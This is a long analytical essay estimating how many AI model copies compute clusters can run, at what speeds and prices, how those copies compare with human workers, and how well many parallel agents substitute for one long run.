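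To run as many copies as possible on 1,000 of these chips, Dean puts one complete model on each. After the weights and a reserve, each chip has 11 terabytes left for KV caches. That is enough for 440 copies per chip with contexts of 20,000 tokens, or 440,000 copies in total. Each step reads about 16 terabytes per chip, so each copy runs at 720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens per second.

To make each copy faster, Dean spreads each model over ten chips and runs only ten copies per model, so the cluster has 100 models and 1,000 copies. Each step reads about 5.3 terabytes with ten times the bandwidth, which gives 1,350 tokens per second. Each copy is 30 times as fast, but the cluster produces only a fifteenth as many tokens. Under Steinhardt's rule, the same gain in speed would have reduced token output by a factor of 5.5.

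Much of the difference comes from the tiny batch. Dean's method gives these results for 1,000 chips, with two settings between the extremes:

| Chips per model | Copies per model | Copies at once | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million |
| 4 | 300 | 75,000 | 230 | 17 million |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 960 | 9.6 million |
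| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.4 million |

The second row matches Dean's forecast for early 2027, in which a company with 4,000 chips runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second. Running copies at 70% of the top speed, as in the third row, allows ten times as many of them. On these assumptions, a developer would choose the last row only for a very urgent serial task.

Both ends of the curve look optimistic. Dean's calculation at the slow end accounts for memory but not arithmetic. A model that uses 10 trillion weights per token needs 2 × 10^13 operations per token, so 20 million tokens per second would take 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The 1,000 chips have the computing power of 100,000 H100s, or about 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. If they were four times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic, as GB200 chips are, running the 440,000 copies would take all of their computing power. At 65% of peak, which Epoch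 AI found in its tests of real racks, they could run about 290,000 copies.

Dean assumes that connections between chips do not slow the model down at the fast end of the curve, and is fairly confident that allowing for them would change the curve little. Erdil's work gives reason to doubt this. The model has 250 layers, so splitting every layer across ten chips would require about 1,000 exchanges between chips per token. At 1,350 tokens per second, each token takes only 0.74 milliseconds, and reading the weights already uses all of that time. The H100's base delay of 6.8 microseconds per exchange would limit each copy to about 150 tokens per second without speculative decoding. The fast end of the curve therefore depends on much shorter delays, which a chip designed for inference could have.

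### Specialized chips

Some hardware avoids most of these exchanges. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, whereas a normal chip is a small piece of one. Cerebras (2026) describes serving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on these wafers. Each wafer has 44 gigabytes of memory beside its processors and can read it at 21,000 terabytes per second, so it can read all of it in about 2 microseconds. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read all of its own memory.

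The model is too large for one wafer, so Cerebras gives each wafer a set of consecutive layers. A token's intermediate results go from one wafer to the next, once per wafer instead of four times per layer. This arrangement would not make a copy any faster on ordinary chips, because the token would still have to wait for each chip in turn to read its weights, but a wafer reads its weights in almost no time.

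OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that the service generates up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. OpenAI opened the August preview only to a small group of customers. If a person's speed is 500 tokens per minute, 750 per second is 90 times human speed, near the top of Amodei's range. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* reports that Kimi K2.6 had reached 981 tokens per second on the same hardware in May. That was nearly seven times as fast as cloud services on ordinary AI chips, which implies that those services run at around 145 tokens per second, within the range of Erdil's ceilings.

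Whole tasks speed up less than text generation does. Cerebras found that GPT-5.6 Sol finished a sample of legal, financial and engineering tasks 5.6 times as fast as on the standard service, and difficult exam questions 6.9 times as fast. If the model really generated text 14 times as fast, about 12% of the original time on the professional tasks must have been spent on something else, such as running tools.

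The wafers' small memory limits how many copies they can run. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so they need at least 12 wafers. That leaves 28 gigabytes, enough for the caches of about 90 copies with contexts of 8,500 tokens. Each additional wafer would hold about 150 more. A GB200 rack has room for 43,000 copies, though it can't run that many at a useful speed. An operator who wants many fast copies therefore has to buy a lot of wafers, and Dean put the cost of owning one at $2 million to $3 million.

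Cerebras announced a faster system, the CS-4, in August 2026. The company says the system produces more than 4,400 tokens per second per user on GPT-OSS-120B, a much smaller model. It also advertises 1,000 tokens per second for models with 10 trillion weights, which is not far below the fast end of Dean's curve. According to SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, the system doubles each wafer's memory bandwidth but leaves its capacity at 44 gigabytes. The CS-4 therefore runs copies faster without making room for more of them, and a 10-trillion-weight model would still fill 114 wafers at 4 bits per weight.

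Ordinary AI chips are also getting better at generating tokens quickly for each user. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* reports that Nvidia's GB300 racks have 20 times the throughput of H100s when each user gets 40 tokens per second, and 100 times when each gets 120. So when an operator triples each copy's speed from 40 to 120 tokens per second, a GB300 rack keeps five times as large a share of its throughput as H100s do.

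These speeds are probably far below any physical limit. Gwern's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* lists ways to run models faster, including chips with one model's weights built into the circuits, models with fewer layers, and programming languages that need fewer tokens. Gwern guesses that a small programming task that took 1.5 seconds on a Cerebras system could eventually take 10 milliseconds. Nobody has combined all these methods, and several of them would produce a different or smaller model, so the guess is weak evidence of how fast a given human-level AI could run soon after training.

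### What providers charge for speed

Prices give a rough idea of the exchange rate in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists output at $80 per million tokens in fast mode and $40 otherwise. The model is the same in both modes. In *The Economics of LLM Inference*, mlechner attributes the difference between such services to batch size and to which requests the chips handle first.

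For the Ultrafast service, OpenAI's *Flagship models* gives a price of three times the standard rate for the GPT-6.2 models until the end of February 2027, and six times after that. The next table assumes that these models gain as much speed as OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol. It shows how many copies a customer could keep writing for the price of 1,000 at standard speed:

| Service | Speed | Price per token | Copies | Total output |
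|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Fast | 2.5 | 2 | 200 | 50% |
| Ultrafast, to February 2027 | 14 | 3 | 24 | 33% |
| Ultrafast, from March 2027 | 14 | 6 | 12 | 17% |

Under Steinhardt's rule, a 2.5-fold speed-up would cost 1.6 times the standard rate, and a 14-fold speed-up would cost 3.7 times. The real prices are surprisingly close, given that Ultrafast launched on a different kind of hardware and that prices also depend on profit margins and demand. These prices don't show how many fast copies a provider could run if everyone asked for them at once.

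OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists batch processing, for work that isn't due within seconds or minutes, at half the standard price. The money for 1,000 standard copies would therefore buy twice as much output if spent on batch processing, and four times as much as it would buy in fast mode.

The premium for speed has fallen quickly. When Anthropic introduced fast mode in February 2026, customers paid six times the standard price for the same 2.5-fold speed-up, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. For the price of 1,000 ordinary copies, a customer could then run 67 fast ones, a third as many as by the end of the year.

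## From copies to human workers

Kimi K2's hypothetical 100-day cluster could run 95,000 copies at 35 tokens per second each. To compare those copies with a workforce, we have to know how much of a person's work each one does in a day. Nobody can measure this directly, because people don't work in tokens. Estimators have used three stand-ins for a human working day:

- the number of tokens that would match eight hours of human thought
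- the number of tokens a model uses to complete tasks that take a person eight hours
- the number of FLOP a human brain does in eight hours, on some estimate of the brain's FLOP/s

With either of the first two, the calculation is:

Workers = tokens the cluster produces per day ÷ tokens per human working day

The third uses FLOP instead of tokens. Dividing a training budget, rather than a daily output, by the same figure gives a number of working days.

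### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) made the best-known estimate of this kind in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, written for Epoch AI. They estimated that OpenAI had the computing power of about 1.1 million H100 chips and used 44% of it, or about 480,000 chips, for inference. At 5 to 30% utilization, that is around 10^25 FLOP a day. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5, but Epoch AI guessed that it uses 50 to 300 billion weights per token. By the 2N rule, each token then takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, and the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

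A second estimate starts from customer usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 4 billion by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day, and adding a quarter for use by other companies' software brings the total to 20 trillion. The first estimate is of the chips' capacity and the second is of actual use, so they should agree only if OpenAI keeps most of its inference chips busy. Epoch AI combined the two into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

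For the human side, Epoch AI took a thinking speed of 380 words per minute. It chose thinking because people think far more than they speak or write. Over eight hours that comes to about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens:

19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

Steinhardt's 500 tokens per minute is almost exactly the same speed. Dean assumed 10 words per second, or 600 per minute, which would lower the count to about 50 million. The assumption that one GPT-5 token gets as much done as one token's worth of human thinking is a much larger source of error than the speed of thought. GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens for translation than a person's thinking time would suggest, as Epoch AI notes, and many more for other work.

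The second conversion avoids that assumption by using tasks of known length. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then checks which tasks a model can complete. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour workday of such tasks would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would do the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people. In the middle of that range, GPT-5 writes about ten tokens for each token of human thought.

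Epoch AI's combined median is 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is near the middle of the task-based range and less than a tenth of the estimate based on thinking speed. It is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million, and hundreds of times the roughly 10,000 people employed at frontier AI companies. The second comparison matters if the developer uses its copies for AI research.

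The estimate is for autumn 2025. With the 1.7 million H100s that Epoch AI estimates for the end of that year, the same 44% share would raise the median to about 11 million workers. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), that chip total probably omits the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which might add another quarter. If OpenAI's inference capacity grew as fast as the world's did in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, and its models still used as many tokens per task, the count would reach about 50 million workers by the end of 2026.

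### The count based on the brain

The third conversion gives a much lower number. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, Cotra's central estimate, it does about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in 24 hours. OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day would then match about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000.

Epoch AI describes this as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, which would make that estimate 50 million. But its two figures, 7 million and 80 million, are 70 and 800 times larger than 100,000. The article's subtitle also mentions "tens of millions" of digital workers, so the ratio and the subtitle may both date from an earlier version of the calculation.

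The brain-based count is also measured in brains working around the clock, while the token-based counts are measured in people working eight hours a day. Converting the brain-based count to eight-hour workers raises it to about 350,000 and narrows the gap with 7 million to a factor of 20.

Most of the gap between the brain-based count and the 80 million comes from the amount of compute assumed for running each AI. At human thinking speed, GPT-5 would use between about 8 × 10^11 and 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is 200 to 1,200 times less than the 10^15 FLOP/s estimated for the brain. Since we have a rough idea of what GPT-5 takes to run, there is little reason to use the brain's figure for it. The brain could still be the better guide if an AI able to do everything a person does needs a far larger model than GPT-5. With Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 FLOP/s for the brain instead, OpenAI's chips would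 match 3.5 million workers, which is within the task-based range.

The next table applies all three conversions to OpenAI's chips, to a single copy and to K2's pre-training budget. At 35 tokens per second each, 6.3 million copies produce 19 trillion tokens a day. A person-year is 250 eight-hour days. The middle row assumes K2 would use as many tokens per task as GPT-5.

| Stand-in for a working day | Size | OpenAI, late 2025 (workers) | One copy at 35 tokens per second (workers) | K2's training budget (person-years) |
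|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 tokens | 80 million | 13 | 775,000 |
| Tokens used on timed tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million | 0.4 to 4 | 23,000 to 230,000 |
| Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP | 350,000 | 0.06 | 420 |

Depending on the method of conversion, the same copy counts as thirteen people or a small fraction of one. Most corrections to the number of copies for memory and utilization are much smaller than this difference.

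### Working hours

A copy can work through nights and weekends. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes up about 40 of them, so a copy that never stops works the hours of about 4.2 full-time employees.

Li and Bye (2026) base their comparison in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* on hours alone. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits AI chip production, to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on frontier models. Multiplying by 4.2 gives the 140 to 700 million full-time employees in Li and Bye's article. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion employees.

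Both numbers in each pair describe the same chips, but they can lead to opposite conclusions. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. At the low end of the range, there are a third as many agents as knowledge workers if we count running copies, but more agents than knowledge workers if we count full-time jobs.

Karnofsky's comparison with the world's workforce has the same ambiguity. If 300 million copies ran nonstop at human pace for a year, they would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time workers. That is about a quarter of the 5 billion people of working age, while Karnofsky put the copies at 5 to 10%. Hadshar's figure of 40 million people for Steinhardt's forecast already includes this adjustment for working hours.

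The extra shifts count only when the agent has work to do in them. An agent checking a large archive can work all night, but one that needs an answer from a human colleague at six in the evening may have to wait until morning. Hours also don't measure speed or quality. Li and Bye point out that agents can work much faster than people, and that the quality of their work varies.

### Longer reasoning, fewer workers

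Many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This often improves the answer, but the chips have to generate every token of the reasoning. If each task takes ten times as many tokens, the same cluster completes a tenth as many tasks and does the work of a tenth as many people.

For OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day, the effect looks like this:

| Tokens for a day's worth of human tasks | Copies at once, at 35 tokens per second | Workers |
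|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 6.3 million | 24 million |
| 8 million | 6.3 million | 2.4 million |
| 80 million | 6.3 million | 240,000 |

The number of copies stays the same, but each copy takes longer to finish a task. In practice the number would also fall, because longer reasoning fills more of each copy's context and reduces throughput. The conversion based on thinking speed doesn't account for this effect and would give 80 million workers in all three rows, because it counts tokens regardless of what they accomplish.

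Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied this reasoning to Amodei's "millions" of copies in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He considered a future in which developers improve their models mainly by using more compute on each task, rather than by training larger models. If they use 100 times as much compute per task, a new model can start on only 1% as many tasks at once. In a footnote, Ord adds that one could equally think of the same number of systems, each running 100 times slower. Amodei's 10 to 100 times human speed would then become 0.1 to 1 times human speed.

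The footnote applies when the reasoning is a single chain that one copy has to write from start to finish. The main text applies when the reasoning splits into parts, because a developer can then assign 100 copies to each task and finish it as quickly as before. Either way, the cluster does a hundredth as many human-days of work per day.

Ord's rule of thumb for capability shows how much depends on the route a developer takes:

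Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, 27 times as much inference per task improves a model about as much as ten times the pre-training compute. Suppose one developer uses ten times the pre-training compute and finishes training in the same time as before. It needs ten times as many chips, and under the Chinchilla rule its model is about 3.2 times as large, so the chips can then run about 3.2 times as many copies as the old cluster could. A second developer keeps its old cluster and model and relies on longer reasoning. Its system is similarly capable, but it has a twenty-seventh as many workers as before. Ord warns against relying too much on such formulas, partly because extra reasoning helps far more with some tasks than with others.

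A developer can also vary the amount of reasoning from task to task, which it can't do with pre-training. Ord imagines spending 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep mathematical problem and the normal amount on an intuitive one. If even one task in a hundred gets 1,000 times the tokens, those tasks use most of the total. The average task then takes about 11 times as many tokens, and the cluster completes about an eleventh as many tasks.

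Longer reasoning also weakens Karnofsky's argument that the first human-level AIs could quickly earn the money to rent more hardware. Ord expects a similar loop if such systems cost much less than human labour. But each tenfold increase in inference could make them up to ten times as expensive to run, and the first ones might cost more than the people they could replace. In that case, researchers could study human-level systems and show them to political leaders before anyone could afford to run them in large numbers.

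### How many tokens a task takes

In the task-based conversion, eight hours of human work count as eight times one hour. Scatter and task length in measurements of coding agents are both reasons for caution about this.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. The largest run of a given problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the smallest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Experts had estimated how long each problem would take a professional developer, but these estimates predicted token use only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.32 (perfect agreement would be 1). Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

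This kind of scatter matters less for a large workforce than for a single task because it averages out over millions of tasks, but differences between models remain. On the same problems, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5. K2's training budget would therefore probably cover fewer person-years than the table's middle row suggests. Using more tokens also didn't reliably improve the work. When Bai and colleagues compared runs of the same problem, accuracy rose a little from the run with the fewest tokens to the next and then levelled off. In many of the high-token runs, the agent repeatedly viewed or edited the same files.

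These totals are mostly input tokens because the agent sends its whole work history back to the model in every round. On average, a coding task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, but with a stored KV cache, the compute per task rises by much less than the token count. Epoch AI priced its 100,000 to 1 million tokens per hour as output. Dividing OpenAI's output by Bai and colleagues' totals would therefore give far too few workers.

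Length matters more to the conversion, because longer tasks may need more tokens per hour of human work, and this would not average out. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, looked for such an effect in December 2025, using a METR chart that shows how task length rises with spending. The length in question is a model's 50% time horizon, meaning the human working time of tasks at which it succeeds half the time. Ord read off these costs per hour of human work, where the human engineer costs at least $120:

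| Model | Shorter tasks or best value | Longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45 minutes) | $120 (2 hours) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5 hours) |

On these figures, the same budget would yield about a ninth as many hours of human-equivalent work from GPT-5 on two-hour tasks as on 45-minute tasks. A worker count based on the 45-minute tasks would therefore be about nine times too high for the two-hour tasks.

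The dollar amounts are probably too high. Ord suspects that the chart overstates the cost of OpenAI's models by several times, because METR estimated it from the prices of an older model, o1. Epoch AI put GPT-5's cost at $1 to $10 for an hour-long task, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. Too high a price per token would raise both GPT-5 figures by the same factor, so it wouldn't change the ninefold ratio. But Ord also divides the budget available for each task by the time horizon, and a model can solve many tasks for much less than that budget. The ratio is therefore moderate evidence that longer tasks need more compute per hour, but it is a poor measure of the size of the increase.

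Token use also depends on how people specify the work. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that careful specification can substantially reduce the number of tokens an agent uses on some coding tasks. A company that learned to write better instructions could therefore run more digital workers on the same chips.

### Only the tasks a model can do

At a 50% time horizon, half of the attempts fail. If the developer can recognise the failures and each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, each finished task takes two attempts on average, and the number of workers halves. If the developer can't recognise them, people have to check all the work, and their time may limit how much gets done.

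More importantly, these counts apply only to tasks the model can do. Epoch AI stresses that 7 million digital workers could not take over the jobs of 7 million people, because most jobs include things that GPT-5 couldn't do with any amount of inference compute. Suppose models could do 80% of the hours in an occupation. Seven million digital workers could cover that share of 8.75 million jobs, but the remaining 20% would still be full-time work for 1.75 million people. Without those people, many of the digital workers would have nothing to do.

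METR's tasks are also a favourable sample, since they are mostly software problems with checkable results. A token count from such tasks gives little idea of how many tokens a model would need to manage a hospital ward or negotiate a contract. Work that no model can yet do has no token count to put in the formula. Epoch AI expects its method to become more directly meaningful as models learn to do more, at least as a lower bound on their economic effect, because models will also do work that no person could.

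## When many copies can replace one long run

Converting copies into workers means treating a copy-year as the same amount of work no matter how many copies share it. That is right for a job like searching an archive, where a thousand copies can do in a day what one copy does in a thousand days, but not for a long proof in which each step depends on the one before.

### Amdahl's law

Most jobs are a mixture of the two. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out how quickly the part that won't divide comes to dominate. If a fraction s of a job must proceed in order, and n copies share the rest equally, then:

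Speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

As n grows, the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ s. If 5% of the job must proceed in order, no number of copies can make it more than 20 times faster. The table applies this to a job that would take one copy 1,000 days:

| Copies | Days to finish | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 145 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 59.5 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 19.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 20 |

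With a thousand copies, 98% of the running time the developer has set aside goes unused, because 999 copies wait while one works through the 50 days of ordered steps. A developer with other jobs can give those copies something else to do. The law limits how soon a single job finishes, but it doesn't limit the total output of a cluster with a long queue. The computer scientist John Gustafson made the related point in 1988 that people who get more processors usually take on bigger problems, and the ordered part often doesn't grow with the problem.

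Only a faster copy can shorten the 50 days. OpenAI sells its Ultrafast service at three times the price for 14 times the speed, and on those terms the ordered part would take less than four days. If a thousand ordinary copies did the rest, the whole job would take about four and a half days and cost 10% more, because the developer would pay the higher price on only 5% of the work.

To use the formula, an estimator needs a value for s, and for most intellectual work nobody has measured one.

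### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has a more general account of which problems can be split into parts and solved in parallel. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI and argues that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and modelling physical systems, requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computing. In an easy Sudoku, for example, a solver can fill in many blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on the others. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much computing as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the stack.

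Formally, a problem with input size N is parallel if a circuit of simple logic gates can solve it with limited width and depth. The width must grow no faster than some power of N, and the depth, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another, no faster than some power of log N. Any problem that needs more depth than this is "inherently serial".

A single forward pass through a language model has a fixed depth, and earlier researchers had proved that it can solve only a narrow class of parallel problems. Generating text gets around that limit, because each new token takes another pass that can build on the last. A long chain of reasoning is therefore serial computation. If many copies each write a few words and then vote, the computation stays shallow no matter how many copies there are.

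Liu and colleagues prove two new results. The first is about diffusion models, which start from noise and refine a whole output over many successive steps. If the underlying network has a fixed depth and the output a fixed size, even infinitely many steps can solve only problems that a fixed-depth network could solve without them. For the second, they construct certain decision problems in which an agent chooses a long series of actions, and prove that even an approximately best strategy is inherently serial.

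The rest is argument. Liu and colleagues assume, as most complexity theorists believe, that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time are inherently serial. They then propose that four broad kinds of problem are inherently serial: predicting cellular automata (grids of cells that change by fixed local rules), predicting the motion of many interacting bodies, making sequential decisions, and answering mathematical questions. The case for cellular automata is strong, since some very simple ones can carry out any computation. The case for mathematics is weaker because it rests largely on the resemblance between a school word problem, where each quantity depends on earlier ones, and a circuit that a computer has to evaluate gate by gate.

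They also concede that the theory is about the worst case, so a parallel method may still handle most of the instances that people meet in practice. They add that an approximate answer may be good enough, and the work of finding one may be much easier to divide. For problems harder than the ones they consider, the number of possibilities to search matters more than the number of steps that must be done in order. Finding a proof of limited length that a computer can check is, in general, a search of that kind.

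The hypothesis is also hard to apply to copies. At 35 tokens per second, a copy already takes 3 million sequential steps in one day, and it takes 3 billion in a thousand days. The theory describes how the number of sequential steps a problem needs grows with the problem's size, so we can't use it to tell whether a particular research project needs more than 3 million.

When a project does need more steps, a developer can sometimes replace some of them with copies that start from guessed results. If each step had two equally likely outcomes, the developer could start a copy from every possible result of the first 30 steps and keep the one whose starting point turned out to be right. Saving those 30 steps would take about a billion copies.

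### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow could break down, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026 a system of AI agents proved that a flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it.

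According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, a figure that also appears in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started:

10,000 agents × 88 hours = 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years

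This is an upper limit, because the company moved some of the agents over from other problems partway through. The token count gives a second estimate. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, which is 118 copy-years at 35 tokens per second. Using the public price of GPT-6 Astra, Willison put the cost of the whole effort, including the other problems, at $15 million for 300 billion tokens. The share for Navier–Stokes would be $6.5 million, though the internal model may cost more or less to run. (Credit for the result is in dispute, as Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes, because two mathematicians had been doing closely related work.)

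So a century of agent time fitted into less than four days, on a problem that people had failed to solve for generations. The search suited parallel work in several ways. The company encouraged groups to explore different approaches, and some tried to prove that solutions always stay smooth while others tried to prove the opposite. Only one group had to succeed, and a computer could check the result. Writing the proof in the checking language Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours.

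Much of the work in the run was also sequential. With 10,000 agents, the average agent wrote 13 million tokens. A separate group of nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then gave that solution to the Navier–Stokes agents as a starting point, and later pooled the most useful ideas from different groups. If the Euler group started at the same time as the others, more than half of the 88 hours had passed before the other agents could build on its solution. Putting ten times as many agents on Navier–Stokes might not have shortened that wait.

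The result is strong evidence that parallel agents can do very hard mathematics. It is weak evidence about how many extra agents it takes to make up for less time, because there was no comparison run. Nobody has reported setting 100 agents to work on the same problem for a year, or 1,000 for 37 days, with the same model and tools.

### Longer runs and more attempts at equal compute

Controlled studies address that rate directly, but on much smaller tasks. For short questions where the system can't check its own answer, one longer chain of reasoning has usually beaten several shorter ones. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck on four sets of mathematics problems, in which longer chains consistently outscored majority votes among shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens.

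Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set one agent against five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. Everyone had the same cap on reasoning tokens. In the kind of team they call an ensemble, workers answer independently on equal shares of the budget and a judge picks the best answer. Average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions was:

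| Reasoning tokens allowed | One agent | Ensemble | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 33.3% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 41.1% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

A budget of 100 tokens is too small for any useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens, splitting the budget among independent workers lowers performance by 8.5 percentage points compared with a single agent. At 10,000, the loss is close to zero, because the single agent gains almost nothing after the first 1,000 or 2,000 tokens and doesn't have to use its full budget.

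Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory. A message from one agent to another is based only on the sender's full context, so it can't contain more information about the answer than that context does. The single agent therefore has an advantage only if it uses its context well. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, a chain of agents passing messages did better than a single agent.

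Whether many agents do better than one can depend mostly on how far the task divides. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four team designs in 260 combinations of model, design and task, allowing each the same total number of steps. In financial analysis, where agents can search news and company filings at the same time, the best team design raised the average score from 35% to 63%. In a planning task based on Minecraft, where each move changes what is possible next, the single agent scored 57% and the teams scored between 17% and 35%. An agent can make a wall in three actions, by looking up the recipe, placing the stones and crafting. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, which left one agent to do all the necessary work.

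On tasks that take hours, giving one agent more time can improve its results very little. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 long tasks, from writing fast code for AI chips to formalizing mathematics, and used a program to score every attempt. On one of them, a machine-learning task, they also varied the length of the run. Agents averaged 52.0 points after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents that shared notes for 6 hours, using the same total agent time as one 12-hour run, averaged 5.4 points more than a single 6-hour agent. Keeping the better of two independent 6-hour attempts also beat the 12-hour run. Of all these experiments, this comes closest to testing directly whether equal copy-time does equal work, but it covers one task and one fairly small model.

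More attempts also bring diminishing returns. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N independent attempts will on average be about:

Best score ≈ μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 adds about 0.7 standard deviations, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds another 0.6. In the experiments, 50 agents working independently achieved between 81% and 100% of the improvement that 100 did. The formula also applies only if something, such as a scoring program, can recognise the best attempt. Otherwise, a developer with 10,000 answers still has to choose one.

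The best balance between the length and number of runs can also depend on the model. *WybeCoder* (2026), which studied writing programs together with proofs that they work, reports that the best balance depended on the total budget and perhaps on how the developer had trained the model. Splitting the work into subgoals for several agents helped Gemini 3, but single agents did better with GPT-5 and two Claude models.

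These results conflict less than they seem to, because a copy learns most from its first stretch of work and less from each later one. While it is still improving quickly, dividing its time among several copies makes the results worse. Once it has slowed down, a fresh attempt helps more than another hour of work, provided there is a way to identify the best attempt. No study has tested a gap close to that between one day and a thousand days, which is much larger than the gap between 6 hours and 12.

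### Sharing what copies learn

Copies have a major advantage over people dividing a project, because a copy that finds something useful can send it to all the others at once, in a form they can use immediately. In one run by Wang and colleagues, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. On the machine-learning task, a team of ten agents with a shared forum averaged 79.0 points, while the best of ten agents working separately averaged 69.1.

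But agents that copy the same solution stop exploring others. Wang and colleagues divided 100 agents in different ways. Ten teams of ten beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average across all 12. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where that comparison was made. On each of those four tasks, a single team scored lower with 100 agents than with 64. Putting a manager in charge made results worse because the workers had to wait for instructions and could share findings only through the manager.

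The Navier–Stokes group had 100 times as many agents as the largest of these teams, so the decline can't be a general law. Wang and colleagues used a much weaker model, made only a few runs with big teams, and gave the biggest ones a forum index that didn't show every post. The Navier–Stokes agents also seem to have communicated sparingly, sending 2.7 million messages, or about one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote.

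Sharing information among agents fails if they leave out what matters. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) gave each of five copies of a small model only part of the evidence needed to choose among four candidates. After discussing it, the copies chose correctly 18% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. A single copy that saw all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time. All five copies mentioned all their private evidence in only 6% of cases.

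Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined nine published studies of agent teams. A team had beaten a single quick answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with several independent answers from the same model, combined without discussion. Six of the nine studies were sceptical to begin with, so this share isn't a fair estimate for the whole field, but it shows how easily the benefit of extra computing can look like a benefit of teamwork.

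### Errors that copies share

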